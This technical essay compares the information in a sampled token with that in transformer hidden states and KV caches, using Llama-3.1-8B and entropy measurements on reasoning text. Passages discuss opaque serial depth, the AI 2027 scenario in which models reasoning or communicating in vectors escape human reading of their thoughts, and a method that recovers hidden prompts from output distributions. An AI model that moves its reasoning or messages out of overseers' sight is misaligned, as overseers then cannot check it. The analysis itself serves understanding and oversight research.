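# How much information a sampled token carries compared with a transformer's hidden states

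## What is being compared, and how large is the gap on paper?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are the items of a fixed vocabulary, and most are words or parts of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token of the text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revise that vector through a stack of layers until the model can score candidates for the next token. Inside the stack, each position in the text has thousands of numbers, but the model outputs a single token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 or 200,000.

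Researchers and forecasters often compare the information in a sampled token with that in a transformer's hidden-state vectors. A token holds about 17 bits and a vector holds tens of thousands, so they argue that letting a model feed its vectors back to itself, or pass them to another model, would give it a channel at least a thousand times wider than text. The arithmetic is right, but what it shows depends on which internal numbers the count includes, what happens to them after the step ends, and what a bit measures. The worked example is Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta released in 2024.

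### One step of generation

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". A tokenizer, a small program separate from the network, cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Here each word is one token. The model looks up each of the five tokens in a table to get its embedding, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

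The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers has an attention block, which fetches information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after a given layer. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) write it as $h_i^{\ell}$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$, so $h_i^0$ is the embedding and $h_i^L$ is the output of the last layer.

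To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each item in the vocabulary. The product is a list of 128,256 scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$o_i = U h_i^L, \qquad p_i(v) = \frac{e^{o_i(v)}}{\sum_u e^{o_i(u)}}$$

"Paris" should get most of the probability. A random draw then picks one token, its embedding goes into the first layer at the sixth position, and the process repeats.

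An online essay, *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, describes two losses of information: one when the residual stream is turned into a distribution over tokens, and another when sampling reduces that distribution to a single token. Nearly all the loss happens in the second step. Computing scores for 128,256 tokens from 4,096 numbers gives 128,256 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, so in exact arithmetic the scores generally determine the final vector, apart from its overall scale, which a normalization step has already removed. Tirosh and colleagues build on this with a model that feeds back the distribution over its 1,024 most likely tokens, whereas most other designs of this kind feed back the hidden state itself.

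### What survives from one token to the next

From this description one might conclude that the model forgets everything except the token. It does not, because of how attention works. At every position, each layer computes keys and values from the hidden state that reaches it. When the model processes a new position, each attention head in the layer forms a query, compares it with the keys of all earlier positions, and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches:

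$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the query, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of the earlier positions, and $d_h$ is the dimension of each key. Past keys and values never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes this cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". One cache entry consists of the keys and values that all layers store for one position.

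When the model reaches the sixth position of the example, its layer 20 can read keys and values computed from layer 19's output at all five earlier positions. Intermediate results remain available even if they never influenced a word of the output.

What the design does restrict is direction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, set this out more clearly than most. For the computation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, the past states within reach are

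$$\{(t', \ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

that is, earlier positions, but only at lower layers. Their word for a stored state is "depth-frozen". A result that first appears at layer 25 stays readable for layers 26 to 32 at every later position, and no layer further down can use it. The output of layer 32 never enters the cache at all, since there is no layer above to read it. At the other end of the stack, layer 1 sees nothing of the past but the embeddings of the tokens. If a late result is to reach the early layers, it has to influence the choice of a token and come back in as input.

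Many statements of the bottleneck ignore what later layers can read from earlier positions. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* describes a heavy limit on how much of the residual stream "can reach the next forward pass" (one run through the stack), with the information passing through a single token. That is accurate for layer 1 of the next pass but not for layer 32, which has access to what the first 31 layers computed at every earlier position.

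The missing downward path matters because it limits how many steps of reasoning a model can perform in sequence without producing anything people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a measure of this limit, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through a point people can interpret, such as a token. For a standard transformer, this length is proportional to the number of layers, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes. Reading from the cache does not extend it, because each read moves information up at least one layer, so information in a 32-layer model can move up at most 32 times. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment with two-part questions that shows the effect of this limit. Sometimes a model works out the first part in such a late layer that too few layers remain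 for the second. Copying the vector from the late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of those failures.

A model can already get around the depth limit by writing tokens. Each token gives the computation another pass through all 32 layers, which is why models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). Feeding back either tokens or vectors therefore adds depth, and the comparison in bits is about how much information each can carry back to the first layer per pass.

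### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of $N$ equally likely items takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so the result of a coin toss takes one bit and a choice among eight doors takes three. This quantity is the raw capacity of a set of $N$ items, and it depends only on $N$.

Real choices are seldom equally likely, and entropy takes account of that. It is the average uncertainty of a random choice $X$:

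$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Suppose a weather station sends one word each morning. The word is "sunny" on half the days, "cloudy" on a quarter, "rain" on an eighth and "snow" on an eighth. A choice among four words has a raw capacity of 2 bits. The entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. It is lower than the capacity because the receiver can often guess the word.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about $X$ from learning $Y$: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$. Suppose the recipient no longer has the word, only a roof sensor that shows wet or dry. A wet reading leaves rain and snow equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. A dry reading leaves a two-thirds chance of sunny and a one-third chance of cloudy, so 0.92 bits remain. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the remaining uncertainty is 0.94 bits, so the sensor supplies 0.81 of the original 1.75 bits.

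Suppose the sensor writes its reading as a 16-bit number and repeats that number 4,096 times. The output then has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, but it still carries 0.81 bits of information about the weather.

### The count for Llama-3.1-8B

The dimensions come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of the model family. The paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000 tokens, while the released model has 128,256. Either size gives 16.97 bits for one token.

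A residual vector has 4,096 numbers. At the usual 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits, about 3,860 times the capacity of the token. On paper, then, the vector at one position can hold as many bits as a text of 3,860 tokens, or several pages.

A cache entry is larger, because every layer contributes to it. Each of the 32 layers stores keys and values (hence a factor of 2) for 8 heads, with 128 numbers per head:

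$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bits}$$

This is 128 KiB of memory for one token of text, and about 61,800 times the token's 16.97 bits. (That 65,536 turns up twice, as the bits in a residual vector and as the numbers in a cache entry, is a coincidence of this model's dimensions.)

The two ratios apply to different proposals. A model that reasons in vectors usually feeds one final hidden state back into its first layer, which gives a ratio of 3,860. If one model passes its cache to another, so that the second can attend to the text at every layer without processing it, the ratio is 61,800 per position.

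The ratio also grows with model size, because doubling the width of the residual stream doubles its bits, while doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit to a token. The Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters use the same vocabulary, but their residual streams are 8,192 and 16,384 numbers wide, so their ratios are about 7,700 and 15,400.

### How far design moves the ratio

The cache takes up scarce memory on the chip, so engineers have spent years making it smaller. This makes the cache ratio much less stable than the ratio for the residual stream.

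In the original form of attention, each query head has its own keys and values. LLaMA 7B, Meta's 2023 model, works this way, and *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) puts its cache at 512 KiB per token. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a quarter the size, at 128 KiB per token. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B use the same technique and need 128 KiB and 56 KiB.

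Some of the numbers that sharing removes carry no additional information. LLaMA 7B stores 8,192 numbers per layer for each position, but it computes them all by linear maps from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so at least half are redundant.

The gap is a little smaller for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so a token carries at most 17.6 bits. The residual stream is 2,880 numbers wide, narrower than that of Llama-3.1-8B, although the model has about fifteen times as many parameters. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 46,080 bits, about 2,600 times the token. A cache entry has 2 × 36 layers × 8 heads × 64 = 36,864 numbers, or 589,824 bits, about 33,500 times the token. Every other layer attends only to the latest 128 tokens, so once a position falls out of that window, half of its cache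 entry is no longer used and the ratio drops to about 16,700.

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes about it differently. The model multiplies the attention input $h$ at each position by a matrix that shrinks it to a short vector $c$, and stores only $c$. Further matrices expand $c$ into keys and values for all heads. In the notation of *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026):

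$$c = W^{DKV}h, \qquad k = W^{UK}c, \qquad v = W^{UV}c$$

In DeepSeek-V2, $c$ has 512 numbers, and a separate part that encodes position has 64. All 128 heads in a layer share these 576 numbers. By Singh's count, the entry takes 69,120 bytes, or 552,960 bits, across 60 layers. That is about half of what Llama-3.1-8B stores, even though DeepSeek-V2 is a far larger model.

Some newer designs don't keep a separate cache entry for every token in every layer. According to *Minima-KV* (2026), only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers use full attention, while the other 48 keep a state of fixed size for the whole text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces a cache that merges the entries of neighbouring positions, and at a context of a million tokens the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. The same V4 model widens the residual stream to several parallel copies, although each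 layer still takes an input of the ordinary width, so the number of bits in the stream depends on whether the copies are counted.

DeepSeek's model of September 2026 has the largest reduction in cache size so far. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token for attention over the full context, 437 times smaller than in the company's first model. The model compresses cache entries, reuses them across layers, and stores them at 4 bits per number. The 890 bytes exclude a second cache for the most recent tokens, which does not grow with the length of the text.

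| Model | What it stores for one token | Bits | Multiple of one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | separate keys and values for every head | 4,194,304 | 247,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | one set for every 4 query heads | 1,048,576 | 61,800 |
| gpt-oss-120b | one set for every 8 query heads | 589,824 | 33,500 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 576 numbers per layer | 552,960 | 32,500 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | keys and values in 16 of 64 layers | 524,288 | 30,800 |
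| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | compressed entries, common to several layers, at 4 bits | 7,120 | 420 |

The multiples for Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-120b use their own vocabularies, and the rest assume 17 bits per token. The multiple falls by a factor of almost 600 from LLaMA 7B at the top to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the bottom, even though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a much stronger model. The size of a cache entry mostly reflects how hard the model's designers tried to save memory, which is enough to make it a poor measure of what a reader can learn from the entry.

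### Where the comparison comes from

A well-known version of this comparison appeared in April 2025 in *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It includes a box on "neuralese", meaning thought that a model carries forward as vectors without writing it down. *AI 2027* assumes a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which gives 16.6 bits per token, "around the size of a single floating point number". The residual stream contains "thousands of floating point numbers", so feeding it back to the early layers would give the model a chain of thought "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information". At 16 bits per number, a vector of about 1,040 numbers holds 1,000 times as many bits as a token, so the 1,000-fold figure is low for any model of current size.

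AI 2027 draws a conclusion about oversight as well as capability. In its scenario, the technique arrives in March 2027, and researchers who used to follow a model's reasoning by reading it now have to ask the model for a summary or try to interpret the vectors. The box is also more careful than much of what followed it. It acknowledges that later passes can see the activations of earlier tokens, and it places the bottleneck only on the path from later layers back to earlier ones.

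Alexander extended the idea from reasoning to communication in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where AIs in one branch of the story send such vectors to each other. The arithmetic is the same, but a model that gets its own vector back at least has the weights that produced it, whereas a different model may be unable to interpret those 4,096 numbers.

Other researchers have made the same calculation for engineering purposes. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, and calls this roughly 2,700-fold difference a "bandwidth gap". *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates only the token's information, which is 15 to 18 bits for vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries. It argues that this cannot grow much, because the vocabulary would have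 to grow exponentially. For Llama-3.1-8B, doubling the information in a token would require a vocabulary of 128,256², or about 16 billion entries, and the model would have to score every one of them at each step. The paper instead proposes having the model predict one vector that stands for several tokens. The aim is to generate text in fewer steps, not to let the model reason without producing text.

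A token can carry at most $\log_2$ of the vocabulary size in bits, as Tirosh and colleagues correctly put it, and it reaches that maximum only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. *AI 2027* is therefore slightly wrong to say that tokens "contain" 16.6 bits each, as are Shao and colleagues when they write that a token "carries" 15 to 18. A token sampled after "The capital of France is" carries far less, and measured averages for ordinary text are also well below 17 bits. Correcting only the token's figure would widen the gap, but the vector's figure is also a maximum and needs a much larger correction.

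### Why a count of states is only an upper bound

The vector takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits to store. It would carry that much information only if all 2^65,536 possible patterns were equally likely and a receiver could tell any two apart.

Some papers that make the comparison build this caution into their formulas. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of $n$ tokens as $n\log_2|V|$ and that of $m$ vectors as $m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of "effective" coordinates in a vector, and $B$ is the number of distinguishable values per coordinate. The formula for vectors still assumes that every combination of values can occur. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) likewise counts reliable rather than stored bits per dimension, and calls its version a simplified upper bound.

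The ratio depends heavily on these quantities. If each of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 numbers held one reliable bit, the vector would hold 4,096 bits and the ratio would fall from 3,860 to about 240. If, in addition, only one coordinate in ten varied independently of the others, the ratio would be about 24. These values are illustrations, not measurements, but the raw count does not rule them out.

Noise is one reason a number can reliably convey fewer bits than a computer uses to store it. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a number that varies with a standard deviation of 1 and arrives with random error of standard deviation 0.3 can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.09), or about 1.8 bits, whether it is stored in 16 bits or 32.

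Shao and colleagues encountered this when they trained a network to pack four tokens into one vector. Ten numbers were enough to recover the tokens with over 99.9% accuracy. But a slight error in the vector could make it decode to a completely unrelated sequence, and they found it practically impossible to train a language model on such vectors. The version that worked used 128 numbers and withstood noise of about 0.3 on each. At 16 bits per number, that is a raw capacity of 2,048 bits. The four tokens account for at most 72 of those bits, and the rest of the capacity went into making the encoding robust.

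The tightest limit on a hidden state's information comes from the number of possible inputs. With fixed weights, the model computes the state from the tokens so far and nothing else, so there cannot be more distinct hidden states than distinct texts. A five-token text such as "The capital of France is" is one of at most 128,256⁵ possible inputs to Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden state at "is" therefore has an entropy of at most 5 × 16.97, or about 85 bits, although storing it takes 65,536 bits. Each further token raises the limit by about 17 bits, so it reaches 65,536 bits only after about 3,860 tokens.

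## How much information does a sampled token carry in practice?

The token's 16.97 bits are a ceiling as well. If a model gives the $N$ items of its vocabulary the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the entropy of the draw is

$$H(p) = \log_2 N - \sum_i p_i \log_2 (N p_i)$$

The sum on the right measures how far the distribution is from uniform. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every $p_i$ equals $1/N$. Llama-3.1-8B would therefore produce 16.97 bits per token only if it gave all 128,256 tokens the same probability at every step, and its output would then be random tokens unrelated to the prompt.

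Entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.08 bits. If four tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, it is 2 bits, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Even with 90% on one token and the other 10% spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy is only 2.2 bits.

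Before drawing a token, the software that runs the model can divide the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. The 99-to-1 choice carries 0.44 bits at a temperature of 2 and 0.0015 bits at 0.5. Greedy decoding, the extreme case of sharpening, always takes the most probable token. It adds no randomness, so anyone with the same model and prompt can work out the whole text in advance, and for that person every token has an entropy of zero.

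### Measurements on reasoning text

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured token entropy in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model about the size of Llama-3.1-8B, over more than a million reasoning tokens. The model generated these tokens at temperature 1 while answering the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If the values are in nats, the usual unit in machine learning, the two thresholds are 0.014 and 0.97 bits. About four in five tokens therefore carried less than one bit, and half carried almost no information.

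Entropy is distributed in the same way in a much larger sample. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 45.9 million tokens by entropy and found that the lowest 60% contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. The tokens came from three Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1.

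For averages, the best source is Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, although they tested only small models, of up to 3 billion parameters. They took two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH-500. Some models read GSM8K's reference solutions and predicted each next token, and some wrote their own solutions. Converted from nats, their averages are:

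| Model | Text | Mean entropy per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | reference solutions | 4.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | reference solutions | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reference solutions | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | its own solutions | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | its own solutions | 0.38 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | its own solutions, GSM8K | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | its own solutions, MATH-500 | 0.65 |

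R1-Distill-1.5B, the only one of these that writes long chains of thought, uses less than 5% of the 17 bits that its vocabulary allows.

If Llama-3.1-8B also averaged 0.8 bits per token, the ratio of 3,860 between its residual vector and its token would rise to about 82,000. But low entropy shrinks the vector's side too. A hidden state depends on nothing except the text so far, and the entropies of successive tokens add up:

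$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} H(X_t \mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})$$

Once the prompt is fixed, 1,000 sampled tokens at 0.8 bits each have a joint entropy of 800 bits. The hidden state at the thousandth token can therefore have at most 800 bits of entropy. A limit based only on the number of possible texts of that length would be 17,000 bits.

### Are the uncertain tokens the ones that matter?

In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the tokens with the highest entropy are mostly connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The tokens with the lowest entropy are word endings, scraps of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because they think the reasoning can branch there. To test this, they lowered the temperature only at the forks, which hurt accuracy on AIME problems much more than lowering it only at the other tokens.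 They then restricted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as when trained on every token, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME problems than when trained on every token. When they trained on only the other 80%, performance declined markedly.

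Guan and colleagues find the same words at the top of the list but treat a cluster of them as a bad sign. In one example, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small mistake while checking its answer, and then gets stuck writing "Wait" repeatedly. Their method stops the reasoning when the average entropy of recent tokens rises well above the average for the whole chain. This raised accuracy compared with letting the models continue reasoning.

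Part of the difficulty is that a single entropy figure mixes several choices. Papamichalis and Ruane separate them. Let $s$ be the total probability of all connectives and formatting tokens at some position. Then

$$H(p) = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of choosing whether to write a connective at all, $H^{S}$ is the entropy of which connective to write, and $H^{C}$ is the entropy among all other tokens, which they call content. Suppose a model will write "12" with a probability of ½, "Wait" with ¼ and "So" with ¼. The entropy is 1 + ½·1 + ½·0 = 1.5 bits, and yet the model has no doubt about the number.

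Using a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, they attribute 26 to 41% of the top fifth of tokens to this kind of uncertainty in models trained on mathematics or on R1's output. Content still accounts for most of the average. In R1-Distill-1.5B's GSM8K solutions, the choice of content contributes 0.50 of the 0.81 bits per token. Content here means anything not on the list, so some of it is surely trivial. In the same model, knowing which connective was sampled gives 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, because a "however" makes some continuations more likely than a "thus" does.

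Deleting parts of a model's reasoning can test whether entropy marks the important tokens. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies with contradictory results. Li and colleagues (2026) removed 80% of the low-entropy steps without losing accuracy, while Huang and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy by discarding high-entropy tokens. Most such studies had no random baseline. Candussio and colleagues added one and tested six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. When they cut at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems, keeping randomly chosen sentences preserved 78 to 90% of its original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89% for the highest-entropy sentences and 40 to 79% for the lowest-entropy ones.

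For single tokens, the researchers found an advantage in keeping the low-entropy ones only in mathematics, and that advantage came from the digits. When the next token should be a digit, the model has only ten candidates and often puts most of the probability on one, so digits have low entropy even though they hold the results of the calculation. When the researchers removed the numbers from the low-entropy selection, it did worse than a random selection.

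Papamichalis and Ruane ran a similar test that used each token's surprisal. They first removed every restatement of the final answer, since a model could otherwise copy it. R1-Distill-1.5B answered 41.2% of the GSM8K questions correctly when given the complete remaining chain, 40.5% when given a random unbroken half of it, and only 8.3% when given the half with the most surprising tokens. Those tokens carry the most bits, but they are hard to read with gaps between them.

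These results conflict less than they seem to. The reinforcement-learning experiment shows where changing the model's choices improves performance, which can be at a connective because much of the later text depends on it. The deletion experiments show what a reader needs to finish the problem. Entropy is a poor predictor of what the reader needs, and the digits suggest a reason. The model predicted them with little uncertainty because it had already done the arithmetic, which a reader may not have done.

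### Surprisal depends on the reader

Token entropy measures the sender's uncertainty before the token is sampled. A reader who sees the sampled token gains information equal to its surprisal, $-\log_2 q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability the reader gave to that token.

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 23, and the model assigns 99% probability to "391", which is a single token for Llama-3.1-8B. A reader who has the question and the same model receives 0.0145 bits from the answer. A reader who sees only the answer, and knows only that it will be one of the 900 three-digit numbers, receives 9.8 bits. The token and the entropy of the model's output distribution are the same for both readers.

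The average works out as follows. If the sender draws from $p$ and the reader predicts with $q$, the reader receives

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

bits per token. This is the cross-entropy. The extra term $D(p\,\|\,q)$, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the reader predicts exactly as well as the sender and positive otherwise. A reader who lacks the sender's context therefore gets more bits out of the same text. Some of those bits may be worthless, of course, as when the reader simply doesn't know the sender's habits of phrasing.

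The table above roughly illustrates this, since a well-calibrated model's average surprisal equals the entropy of its predictions. On the same GSM8K solutions, the average is 4.2 bits per token for GPT-2 and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the text is the same, the sixfold difference comes from the models. Not all of it reflects skill at prediction, since the two models split text into tokens differently and Qwen2.5-1.5B may have seen some of these solutions in training.

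For the best current language models, the relevant figures are pretraining losses, which are cross-entropies on unseen text. Developers rarely publish them, but OpenAI did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity (another name for this loss) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

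The summary gives these numbers without a unit. If they are nats per token, they equal 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. At four bytes per token, the last would be 0.27 bits per byte. If they are already in bits, a token carries less information, and if OpenAI measures per byte, a token carries several times more. The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. One that splits text into smaller pieces spreads the same information over more tokens, so its loss per token looks better. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this and finds that doing so shifts some models' scores by over 20%.

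The loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, whichever unit is used. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured all its models on the same held-out sample of its own code. They calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February. Because the code was the same for every model, its tokens carried fewer bits only because the models had become better at predicting them.

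Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) presents in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but the curve doesn't give a second figure in bits. Each company uses its own data and units, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. OpenAI's figures are also for code, and those for ordinary prose could well be higher or lower.

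### The narrowing happens at the draw

As the count of equations and unknowns suggested, nearly all the loss comes when the software draws one token. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that the full distribution determines the final hidden state up to a linear map. The proof is short. Write $h$ for the last hidden state and $u_i$ for the row of the output matrix $U$ that belongs to token $i$. The softmax function gives

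$$\log p_i = u_i \cdot h - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ is the same for every token, so it disappears when one subtracts the log-probability of a reference token $r$:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (u_i - u_r)\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is linear in $h$. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so writing the equation for 4,096 tokens besides the reference gives $Ah$, where $A$ is the square matrix whose rows are the differences $u_i - u_r$. If $A$ is invertible, the probabilities of these tokens and the reference, 4,097 out of 128,256, contain all the information in $h$. Someone who knows $U$ can solve for $h$ itself, and someone who doesn't still has the same information in different coordinates.

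The condition on $A$ can fail if some tokens have almost redundant rows. Nazir and colleagues had this problem with the first tokens of the vocabulary and got better results with a random set of 100 more tokens than the hidden state has numbers. The probabilities must also be precise, since rounding them makes the recovered hidden state less accurate.

They used the method to recover hidden prompts. A second network took the reconstructed hidden states as input and generated a guess at the prompt. With the distribution from one step of Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24.3% of test prompts word for word. An earlier method that uses generated text recovered 21.1%, although it got more of the individual words right. With the distributions from 64 steps, the new method recovered 51.1%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 32.6% with 32 steps.

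So the distribution that enters the draw can hold everything in the final hidden state, and one token number comes out. (Some designs avoid this step by feeding a weighted mixture of tokens back into the model.) How much that number reveals about $h$ again depends on who is reading. For a reader who does not know $h$, the mutual information is

$$I(X;h) = H(X) - H(X \mid h)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the reader's uncertainty about the token, and $H(X \mid h)$ is the average entropy of the model's distribution, the quantity that Wang and colleagues measured. The second term is randomness from the sampler that was not in the hidden state beforehand, so the reader can learn nothing from it about what the model had computed.

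In the multiplication example, the reader without the question starts with 9.8 bits of uncertainty. If the model puts its remaining 1% of probability on a single wrong number, the sampler accounts for 0.08 bits, and the other 9.7 are about the hidden state. A reader with the same model and prompt could already have computed $h$, and learns only the result of the draw. Greedy decoding removes the sampler's share, so the token has zero entropy for the sender, but an outsider can still learn a lot from it, all of which reflects the model's computation.

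How much information a token adds also depends on which layer of the model's next pass uses it. Layer 32 can already access most of the previous position's computation through the cache, so the new token adds little beyond which token was sampled. Layer 1 lacks that access and could not have predicted "391" from "17 × 23", so the token gives it a product that took the whole stack to compute. The average of less than a bit per token is therefore a poor estimate of what a model gains by writing down its reasoning, though I know of no layer-by-layer measurement of surprisal that would quantify the difference.

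### Text also runs far below its capacity

Capacity adds up over a sequence, so 100 Llama-3.1-8B tokens can carry up to 1,697 bits. A sender with no token limit can therefore convey any finite amount of information in text, though longer text takes more time and space. In practice, the sender needs many more tokens than they would if each token carried its full capacity.

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, calculated how much memory one task requires. A language model reads a log of permissions that administrators grant, withdraw and restore, then says whether a given service may act now. The answer depends only on the current state of the permissions, which has 72 components in their benchmark. A memory needs 110 to 281 bits to hold the information needed to answer, which fits in 7 to 17 tokens at about 17 bits per token.

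None of the models Guo and Guo tested could use a code that dense. Writing the state in plain language, with one line per component, took about 20 tokens a line, or about 1,440 tokens if every component needs a line. A more compact notation took about 10.5 tokens per component, but the models read it less reliably. Twenty tokens can hold 340 bits, and a component has no more than about 4 on average, so the plain-language text was redundant by a factor of nearly 100. Guo and Guo note that these counts apply to the wordings they tried, and that a shorter one that models can read may exist.

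Extra token capacity did not help by itself. Qwen2.5-14B had to keep its own running record of the permissions in at most 256 tokens, which could have held over 4,000 bits. It used only 171 tokens on average, and after 256 events its answers were no better than chance. The model had dropped components that it classed as inactive, and the permission being asked about appeared in the record in only 8 of 80 cases. The same model made only one error in 35,744 readings of single log lines. When ordinary code used those readings to update the state and the model saw only the resulting state, it answered 80% of the questions correctly.

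## Does a hidden state contain anything the text does not?

For a receiver who has the same model and the same text, it does not. The state depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, so anyone with both can run the model and get the same 4,096 numbers, apart from small rounding differences between runs. For a text $S$ and a hidden state $h = f(S)$, this means

$$H(h \mid S) = 0$$

Sampling doesn't change the result. The random draw happens after the last layer, and the token it produces becomes part of the text.

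The argument also covers the key-value cache. Magarshak (2026) states in a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* that a cache entry is a deterministic function of the tokens up to its position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They had each model generate 30 tokens greedily, once with a cache and once recomputing all keys and values at every step, and the outputs were identical. The cache saves time but adds no information. Qasim and colleagues conclude that only the residual stream carries information, but their proof also works at layer 0, where the residual stream is just the token embeddings, so the text already contains that information.

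It follows that a hidden state can't be more informative than the text about anything else either. Let $Y$ be whatever the receiver wants to know, such as the author of the text or the answer to a question in it. The data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Y; h) \le I(Y; S)$$

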